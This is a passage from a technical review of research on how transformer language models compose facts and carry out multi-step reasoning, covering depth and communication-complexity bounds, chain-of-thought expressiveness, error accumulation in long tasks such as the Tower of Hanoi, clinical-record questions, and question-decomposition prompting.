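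Each hop also takes up depth. In the trained four-hop model, changing the first bridge entity affected the answer mostly through the first layer, changing the second did so through layers 2 and 3, and the later ones worked through higher layers. Yao and colleagues proved a minimum depth for this kind of task, on the assumption that where the model directs its attention doesn't depend on the person in the question. For some sets of relations, the number of layers L needed for k hops satisfies

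L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits used for each value in a hidden state, d is the number of values in a hidden state, and H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that each gather information from other positions). The required depth grows in proportion to k, but the constant is tiny. For the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768 and H = 12, and assuming 16-bit values, 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The theorem therefore requires only one layer for a four-hop question. The better evidence that hops use up layers is what the trained model actually did.

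### From small models to frontier models

All these studies involve facts stored in the model's weights. In the seven-sentence test in *Physics of Language Models*, the facts are in the prompt and the names and years are random, so training can't have prepared any particular fact for use as the second step. The account therefore can't explain why most models did barely better than guessing on that test.

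All the models gave a person's birth year correctly at least 99% of the time when the prompt stated it directly and had no unrelated text. They failed when they first had to work out whose birth year to look up. This was also true with different wordings, other kinds of facts, and networks that mixed attention with other designs. *Physics of Language Models* recommends including simple multi-hop examples early in pretraining, on the grounds that later training is better at sharpening skills than at adding them. The 64 training runs did not test this recommendation.

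Llama 3 8B Instruct is about the size of the largest models in that test, yet in Balesni and colleagues' experiment it could combine two facts from a prompt that also contained facts about ten other couples. Meta had trained it on roughly 15 times as much text as those models were trained on, and then taught it to follow instructions. The two tests differ in other ways, but the result suggests that models can learn the procedure with enough training.

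Latent composition of stored facts therefore seems to need both a general procedure for using one result to look up another and a second fact that this procedure can reach. The evidence for this is strong in the small models, where researchers controlled both. The claim that the same holds in commercial models is an inference.

If it does, it could explain why models fail on facts they have just learned through fine-tuning but do better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-hop questions about real facts. A sentence like "Lennon's wife was born in Tokyo" gives Yoko Ono's birthplace after a mention that doesn't name her, and pretraining data may contain many such sentences about well-known people and places. After training on one of them, the model may be able to use Ono's birthplace after other first hops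 too, so the two facts in a test question need not have appeared together. The same reasoning fits the Scala experiment, where the second facts came from pretraining.

But that experiment also conflicts with Johnston and colleagues' rule, because the new facts about Nadia worked as first hops though they had never appeared in a two-hop example. Large models may represent familiar things like Scala consistently enough that any fact leading to them can serve as a first hop, as Zhang and colleagues saw in small models after long training. Researchers could test the account on models with public training data by counting how often each fact appears as a continuation and checking whether this predicts success better than how often the fact appears at all.

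## Mathematical limits on composing functions

Better training can help a model combine facts only if some setting of its weights would let it do so. Theorists study whether such a setting exists, leaving aside whether training would find it. They fix the size of a transformer and try to prove that no values of its weights would let it solve a given problem.

### One layer and two lookup tables

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies a problem that closely resembles a two-hop question. The prompt contains two tables, g and f. For example, g could list people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen") and f the mothers' professions ("Helen is a doctor"). The prompt then asks for the profession of John's mother. If x stands for John, the model has to return f(g(x)) immediately.

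Their main theorem is about a transformer with a single layer. Suppose that the layer has H attention heads, that its vectors have d values, that it stores each value in p bits, and that each table has n entries. The layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof treats the layer as a conversation between three people:

1. Faye knows the table f, Grace knows the table g, and all three know x. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other. Xavier has to work out f(g(x)).
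2. Grace can simply look up g(x) and send it. Faye doesn't know g, so she can't tell which entry of f Xavier will need and has to describe her whole table.
3. There are nⁿ possible tables, so Faye needs log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits to say which one she has. With four entries there are 256 tables, which takes 8 bits. If she sends only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages, so at least two tables must share a message. Xavier can't tell those two apart, and he will get one of them wrong if he needs an entry where they differ.
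4. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the prompt. Faye can summarise her part of that average with d numbers for the weighted sum and one for the total weight. Across all the heads, that makes H(d + 1)p bits.
5. If the layer always composed correctly, Faye could therefore get by with H(d + 1)p bits. When that is less than n log₂ n, step 3 rules it out.

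The layer averages over the entries of f before it has found g(x), so it can't pick out the entry it needs. Peng and colleagues note that g hardly matters to the proof. One layer can fail even on a single lookup, such as "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token, because that position doesn't yet contain information about Einstein's name.

For a layer with 32 heads, vectors of 4,096 values and 16 bits per value, the left side is 32 × 4,097 × 16 = 2,097,664 bits. The right side exceeds this when n is above about 124,000, so the theorem applies only to tables with more entries than that. At about eight tokens per entry, two tables of 124,000 entries would take up about 2 million tokens of the prompt. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate for random tables. This minimum is about 18% for tables of about 248,000 entries and never exceeds a third.

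The figure of 124,000 is uncertain because d is the embedding dimension in the theorem but the size of each head's output in the paper's definitions. In this example, each head's output would normally have 4,096 / 32 = 128 values. With d = 128, the limit falls to about 5,300 entries, or a prompt of about 85,000 tokens, which GPT-4o could read. Under either definition, the theorem covers one layer, and a model of this size typically has about 32.

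The inequality is false when the precision p is large enough, but Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, proved that one layer still needs to grow with the tables, even with infinitely precise numbers. Unlike Peng and colleagues' proof, theirs has to limit the size of the small network that processes the output of attention. They also point out that two layers are enough to compose two functions.

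### What another layer changes

The obvious next question is whether deeper models run into the same trouble with longer chains. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first proof for several layers that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. Their task chains L functions, and every function after the first takes both the previous result and a new part of the query:

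i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_(L−1))

The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, with the query at the end. A decoder, the kind of transformer in which each position can use only earlier positions, fails at this task with L layers whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(1/16^L)

Here n is the length of the prompt and d is the size of each head's output. The product Hdp, which measures how much information attention can carry to one position, must therefore grow at least as fast as n^(1/16) for one layer, n^(1/256) for two and n^(1/4,096) for three. With one more layer, a transformer can solve the same task with a constant number of heads and an Hdp that grows only as a power of log n, which is exponentially smaller for large n.

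The bound does not limit models of realistic size in practice. With 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. The bound would rule out two layers of that size only if the prompt had at least 2^(16 × 256) = 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, a number with over 1,200 digits. The theorem matters because its growth rate shows that extra width is a very poor substitute for a missing layer.

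The number of layers needed also depends on reading order. An encoder, in which every position can see the whole prompt, needs only about log L layers for the task. Nobody has proved a similar limit for encoders, and Chen and colleagues show that such a proof would settle long-standing questions about circuits.

Two papers from 2026 extend the result. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* covers models that replace some full attention layers with linear attention, which needs less computation. Even 2^(3L²) linear layers after each full layer do not make up for missing full layers. In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker bound for a more general version of the task.

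Some chains need far fewer layers than hops. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies a simpler chain of k lookups in the prompt and shows that a decoder can follow it with log₂ k + 2 layers, rounded down, so 16 hops take 6 layers and 1,000 take 11. The decoder needs so few layers because it repeatedly doubles the number of hops covered. Each position first finds where one hop leads, then combines two single hops into a double hop, two double hops into four, and so on, with all positions working in parallel. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) finds a similar pattern for searching a network of connected points, where the distance the model can search grows exponentially with the number of layers.

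### Fixed depth and written steps

Another group of results compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with the same number of layers for inputs of any size and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input size. A majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

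Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it answers without writing out intermediate steps. They assumed that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A shallow circuit can do each operation in a transformer layer, including averaging over the whole input, so a circuit of fixed depth can simulate a fixed number of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real model uses. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that also makes transformers quick to train.

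This limit still allows a transformer to answer a two-hop question, because a shallow circuit can easily look up any fixed number of table entries in a row. The difficulty arises when the number of steps grows with the input. Yao and colleagues give an example with only five entities, in which each relation rearranges the five. If a question can chain any number of these relations, no transformer of fixed depth can answer every question, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class in which circuits can get slightly deeper as the input grows. Most theorists believe this assumption, but no one has proved it. As of August 2026, it was still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

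Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit, because each new token gives the model another pass through its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute for different lengths of chain of thought. The second row below uses a tighter bound from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
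| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

To prove what the model gains, Merrill and Sabharwal show that it can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Each token the model writes records one step of the machine. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the model adds up all the past movements to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation, so the result applies to a model that closely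 resembles real ones but isn't identical to them.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that when the number of steps in a chain of thought is at least proportional to n, raising that number to any power above 1 lets transformers solve new problems. For example, they can solve some problems in n^1.01 steps that they can't solve in n. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, though it makes similar assumptions about the architecture.

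Added depth also helps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can follow the state of any machine with fixed memory, and can tell whether two points in a network are connected. The proof uses a model that repeats the same layers, but the result also gives guarantees for ordinary models. With 32 layers, some setting of the weights can follow a machine's state over inputs of up to 107 tokens and test connections in networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the figures rise to 440,000 tokens and 2.1 billion points.

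### Why the theorems don't explain two-hop failures

Peng and colleagues present composition as a possible cause of hallucinations. They open with a model that gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father, although the prompt stated who the father was and when he was born. But their theorem applies only to one-layer models composing functions with thousands of entries, while the model in this example had many layers and only two facts to combine. They acknowledge both restrictions and call complexity results of this kind "mere warnings".

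The theorem applies even less to facts stored in the weights. Faye's message has to be long because f is in the prompt and could be any table. If f is fixed and the model has learned it, Xavier already knows it and Faye has nothing to send. The proofs by Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues allow each position unlimited computation, so in their setting a single position could store both tables and compose them on its own.

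Test results also suggest that moving information around the prompt is not the main obstacle. If it were, models should do worse with facts in the prompt than with facts from memory, but the large models that Detkov and colleagues tested did far better on two-hop questions when the prompt supplied the facts.

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves composition limits for state-space models, a rival architecture, and warns that such limits don't automatically apply to other tasks. Many tasks involve composition in a loose sense, but converting one into explicit tables may make the input exponentially longer. The limit applies only if the conversion avoids this growth and keeps the information in the right order.

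Even so, depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it writes a token. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task* with a problem whose steps are hard to do in parallel. An object can have any of 60 orientations, and the model must identify the one that results from a list of rotations. They trained small transformers on an abstract version. Models that wrote down each intermediate result were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about chance (1.7%).

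Models that answered without written steps could follow only so many rotations:

| Layers | Rotations the model could follow |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

These models' training included the correct intermediate result after every rotation, so a lack of guidance is unlikely to explain the limit. Depth therefore does limit the number of steps, but the limit is high, and in this test it rose much faster than the number of layers. The eight-layer models could compute about as many steps as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction guarantees for 32 layers.

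Combining stored facts may take more layers than this. Doubling works when every table entry has its own position in the prompt and the model can look ahead from all of them in parallel. A model answering from memory has no position for John Lennon until it has worked out that he performed "Imagine", so it may have to take the hops one at a time. This would fit the sharp drop at four hops in Greenblatt's test, and Yao and colleagues' finding that some trained models carry out later hops in higher layers. But this is an inference, because none of these proofs establishes it for models of realistic size.

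Even so, a model can fail on problems that need far fewer layers than it has. He and colleagues described the rotation problem in words to Qwen3-32B, a far deeper model than their own, and included a table of what each rotation does. It answered 62% of the four-rotation questions correctly with a chain of thought and at most 3% without one, although two trained layers can follow eight rotations. The large model had enough layers but had not learned in training to use them for this problem.

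A theorem about what a transformer can compute doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. He and colleagues also tested a different set of 60 elements, for which a circuit of fixed depth can combine a list of any length. Their four-layer models still reached only 25% accuracy on lists of 128 when they answered at once. The researchers attribute this to training, but four layers may also have been too few, since the theory shows only that some fixed depth is enough. Similarly, transformers can in principle solve any polynomial-time problem with a long enough chain of thought, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) lists many experiments in which accuracy dropped sharply on longer problems even though the models wrote out their reasoning.

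## Long chains and logic puzzles with written reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps frees a model from the limit its depth imposes, but it doesn't make the steps correct. A long solution gives a model many chances to make a mistake, and an early one can spoil every step that builds on it. The small transformers of He and colleagues wrote out 128 rotations without an error, but they had trained on exactly that task. General-purpose models usually haven't trained on the exact task they are given.

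### How small errors add up

The calculation that Trivedi and colleagues used for multi-hop questions applies to any long solution. If mistakes are independent and any one of them makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets all h steps right with probability pʰ. At 99% per step, it finishes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37%.

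Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to ask how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to some level s. Setting pᴴ = s and solving for H gives

H = ln s / ln p

If the required success rate s is 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can handle about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can handle about 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in single-step accuracy makes the feasible task about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make fast progress look slow.

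The formula can also greatly overestimate how well models do. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joined school maths problems from GSM8K into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one chain, Weng earns $10 by babysitting for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the price and gets $15 from her parents and twice as much from her grandparents, so she still needs $5. James then writes a 5-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year.

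They gave such chains to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, which could write out its reasoning:

| Problems in the chain | Predicted by pʰ | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 82.79% |
| 2 | 68.54% | 35.06% |
| 3 | 56.75% | 20.07% |
| 4 | 46.98% | 6.70% |
| 5 | 38.89% | 3.57% |

Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the shortfall on their own. If the problems in a chain are picked at random, the average success rate for pairs is still the square of the average for single problems.

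Motwani and colleagues think that chains demand skills that single problems don't. The model has to find the earlier answer, apply a conversion such as "ten times Answer 1", and put the result in the right place. They represent these skills with an extra factor σ, so that the chance of getting the next problem right is p × σ instead of p. The table implies values for σ of about 0.51 at the second problem, 0.69 at the third, 0.40 at the fourth and 0.64 at the fifth. Most of the loss in accuracy seems to begin as soon as there is any earlier answer to carry forward, since σ should fall steadily if the model were gradually losing track as the chain grew, and it doesn't. The figures are too noisy to be sure, however.

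Training results support the idea that solving chained problems is a separate skill from solving single ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems, the model still solved only 39.42% of pairs and 18.37% of triples. Training on chains raised its score on pairs to 58.51%, while its score on single problems rose by only about three points.

However, the comparison is flawed because putting a new number into a problem changes the problem and its answer, so the later problems in a chain are not the ones on which the model scored 82.79%. The altered problems may be harder for the model because the new numbers are more awkward or because it saw the original problems in training. Testing each altered problem on its own would show how much of the shortfall comes from these changes.

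### Fragments of familiar calculations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) documented failures on long problems by testing GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of task. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was Einstein's puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. The third was choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing any two that are next to each other. This last task can be solved efficiently with dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and builds the full answer from them.

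They described each problem as a computation graph, the same kind of structure that GSM-∞ uses for arithmetic. The graph for 7 times 49 starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and 6 carries over. Multiplying 7 by 4 and adding 6 gives 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The depth of the graph is the longest route from an input to the answer, and its width reflects how many values the calculation needs in parallel.

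Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 59%. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. A much longer training run, costing $50,000, did not produce the late improvement that Wang and colleagues saw in their small models.

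To explain this, Dziri and colleagues proposed that models match fragments of a calculation to fragments they saw in training, without learning the general procedure. The partial calculations behind a model's correct answers had appeared more often in the training data than those behind its wrong answers. Of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size not in the training data, 82.3% had at least one error in the written steps.

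The evidence for matching is suggestive but not decisive, since common fragments may also be easier. Dziri and colleagues also found that most wrong values in the deeper layers of the graphs came from a correct operation on a wrong input. They took this as a failure to compose steps, but it fits plain error accumulation at least as well, since a single early mistake would pass wrong inputs to the steps that depend on it.

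They also proved that errors in a repeated operation must overwhelm a model under certain assumptions. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability at most c, then its accuracy on very long problems can't stay above

c / (c + ε)

With ε at 1%, this ceiling is about 9% when c is 0.1% and 90% when c is 9%. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on models rarely recovering from mistakes. That assumption was reasonable for models that wrote one solution from start to finish, but is a poor one for models that check their work and try again.

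### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

By 2025, reasoning models did exactly that, at least some of the time. Researchers at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of them on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
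| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one gap, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given pattern | Grows in proportion to n |

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. With its reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more.

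Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the design of the tests.

One complaint was that some solutions were too long for the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks need but not for the 8,191 that 13 need. Failures on larger towers were therefore uninformative, and Shojaee and colleagues removed towers of more than 12 disks in a revised version. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models stopped early to keep their answers short. In one replication, a model did write that it was stopping to avoid a long answer.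 Stopping early can't explain most of the failures Shojaee and colleagues saw, because the models usually made an illegal move early on, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten.

Lawsen was also right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, but the original test marked models wrong for failing to solve these puzzles. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The main result on this puzzle still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs.

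A third complaint concerned the instructions for Blocks World, which required the shortest solution even though the scoring accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder, so models may have spent effort on a requirement that wasn't scored. The criticism is fair, but it applies to only one of the four puzzles.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, but the result is easy to believe because many textbooks and websites contain such programs. It shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves, which was what Shojaee and colleagues had measured.

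Shojaee and colleagues had also found that when they put the full method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point as before, on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They considered this surprising, since following a method should be easier than inventing one. But if the models already knew the method, as Lawsen's test suggests, their trouble was in carrying it out, and being given it would not help.

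Even then, a model could choose a wrong move, or choose a right one and lose track of where the pieces are. *LEAD* (2026) separates these mistakes by giving models the best strategy and making them write down each move and the resulting position.

### Does a sudden collapse mean that reasoning has stopped?

The sharpness of the collapse impressed many readers, but a model with a small, constant error rate would show one too. Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so pʰ drops quickly:

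| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Almost 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% |

A model that always used the correct method but made a mistake once in every hundred moves would solve most five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles and almost no nine-disk ones. A steep drop in accuracy as disks are added is therefore not evidence that a model has switched from reasoning to guessing.

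But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, and in River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves. Its error rate therefore depended on both the puzzle and the puzzle's size. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. The puzzles also differ in how much there is to consider at each move. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the number of possible actions and how local their effects are matter, as well as the length of the solution.

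Random sampling of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, down from 18.2%.

The most puzzling finding is still that the models write less reasoning as problems get harder, which accumulated errors alone would not cause. Lawsen's suggestion that models misjudge how much they can write would fit this, but nobody in this exchange tested it. The experiments show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred exact moves in text, and sometimes not even eleven, but they don't show that written reasoning has a fixed limit.

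### Carrying out a plan someone else has made

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution without planning or recall. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. For example, if "crane" stood for 25 and "table" for −7, the correct replies would be 25 and then 18.

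Nearly all the models got the first turn right. When they had to reply without writing any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns correctly. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors these replies contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier replies were all correct, but they also got worse when those replies contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Models learn in pretraining to continue a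 text in the way it began, so they tend to follow wrong sums with more wrong sums.

This effect can't explain why a model makes its first mistake, since there are no earlier ones to imitate. It also can't explain the shortfall in Motwani and colleagues' chains if one wrong answer anywhere makes the final answer wrong. It matters when a model has a chance to recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery harder.

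The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 was no lower when every earlier reply was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or deleting their old reasoning between turns may have helped. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that did not reason.

Sinha and colleagues then asked how many numbers a model could add in a single reply and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With it, the results were very different:

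| Model | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5 would need an error rate below about one in 9,750 steps to reach its score. That is far lower than the error rates at which the Tower of Hanoi becomes impossible in the table above. These models were only months newer than those in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which suggests that the earlier collapse was not a permanent limit.

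But adding a list of numbers is easier than most long tasks. The prompt lists every word in advance, so no lookup depends on an earlier result, and a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. The task resembles Greenblatt's addition questions more than his chains. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the work could be done in parallel, and that real tasks involve many possible actions and more ways to go wrong.

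Their optimism about small gains in accuracy should also be weighed against the results of Motwani and colleagues. Better accuracy on single steps lets a model complete much longer tasks only if the steps stay equally reliable inside a chain. They seem to have stayed reliable when GPT-5 added numbers, but they did not when a model with 3 billion parameters worked through linked word problems.

### Long reasoning in late 2026

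By late 2026, the best models could complete chains of reasoning far more demanding than these puzzles. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Lance Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*).

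A single invalid step makes such a proof fail, so a model that left its mistakes uncorrected could not produce a valid one. But a model doesn't have to get every step right the first time, because a proof checker reports the steps that fail and the model can repair them. In Dziri and colleagues' formula, this makes c large, so accuracy no longer has to vanish as the proof gets longer. A model with an ordinary error rate on individual steps can therefore still produce a correct long proof, as long as something catches the errors.

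Models are still somewhat unreliable on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Such lapses could matter in long tasks, which contain many easy steps. However, most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so these results are weak evidence about chains of reasoning in text.

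Newer models have also been tested on some of the original puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

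Their interpretation is less well supported than their observation. They expected performance to decline gradually if a model was genuinely reasoning, and treated abrupt falls as a sign of fragile shortcuts. But they also use the formula pʰ, which predicts an abrupt fall for the Tower of Hanoi even when a model follows the right method. The models they tested were no longer the leading ones by December 2026, so these results can't show how the newest models would do.

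### Questions about patients' records

Most practical questions lack the exact rules of puzzles. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, looked for the same decline in questions that clinicians wrote about real patients' health records. A one-hop question might ask for the patient's allergies, while a three-hop question might ask whether the patient qualifies for extra breast cancer screening under current guidelines. Four-hop questions require combining at least four parts of a record, for example to summarise every specialist consultation.

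Accuracy on the 301 questions fell with the number of hops:

| Model | One hop | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking | 34.2% | 30.4% | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 26.1% | 23.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 28.3% | 28.6% | 23.5% |

The overall decline is statistically significant for every model, and Basu found it in the reasoning model o4-mini too. But the models failed on most questions that needed only a single fact. Something other than composition must have caused those failures, and it probably caused many of the failures on questions that needed more than one fact.

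Missing information might explain the decline, since Basu cut each record to 8,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. To check whether this was unfair to the harder questions, he measured how often the shortened records contained material from the correct answer. They did so more often for questions with two or more hops, but the check seems to rely on matching words, which a long answer passes more easily than a short one. In a better test, he gave Claude four times as much text. Its accuracy stayed at 30.6% for one hop and fell to between 14 and 20% for the rest. Cutting the records therefore doesn't seem to have caused the decline, although even the longer versions may have left out important entries.

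The experiment provides little evidence about whether extended reasoning would help, because Claude used only 70 to 136 of its 3,000 available thinking tokens on average. Telling it to reason in four explicit steps made it more cautious but not more accurate. Invented or false statements fell from 9.6% of answers to 0.3%, while omissions, which include refusals and irrelevant replies, rose from 58.8% to 76.1%.

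Basu's hops also differ from steps in a chain, where each step depends on the one before. Summarising every consultation, for example, requires finding many entries, but each can be found without first understanding another. If a four-hop question were four one-hop questions in a row, each as hard as those in the test, GPT-5.4 would answer about 2% of the four-hop questions correctly, but it answered 23.5%. The number of hops still helps predict which questions a model is likely to get wrong. Basu did not measure the compositionality gap, so the results can't show how often the models failed to combine facts they had found.

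## Splitting a question into parts at run time

In a chain of thought, the model has to find the steps of a problem itself. Other remedies that also leave the weights unchanged split the question into parts and have the model answer those. Press and colleagues proposed one of these, called self-ask, in the 2022 paper that measured the compositionality gap in GPT-3. Their prompt contains four hand-written demonstrations, according to *Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (2022), and leads the model to write and answer sub-questions before giving a final answer.

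Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the splitting from the answering. The model first lists the sub-questions, then answers them in order, with the original question last. On the Yoko Ono question, the two methods would go like this:

| Step | Self-ask | Least-to-most prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model asks "Who performed Imagine?" | The model lists "Who performed Imagine?" and the original question |
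| 2 | It answers "John Lennon" | It answers the first with "John Lennon" |
| 3 | It asks "Who was John Lennon's spouse?" | It gets the original question again, below the first answer |
| 4 | It answers "Yoko Ono" | It answers "Yoko Ono" |

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a GPT-3 model, though not on two-hop questions about stored facts:

| Test | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
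| SCAN commands that need long action sequences | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Joining the last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K maths problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K problems with at least five steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

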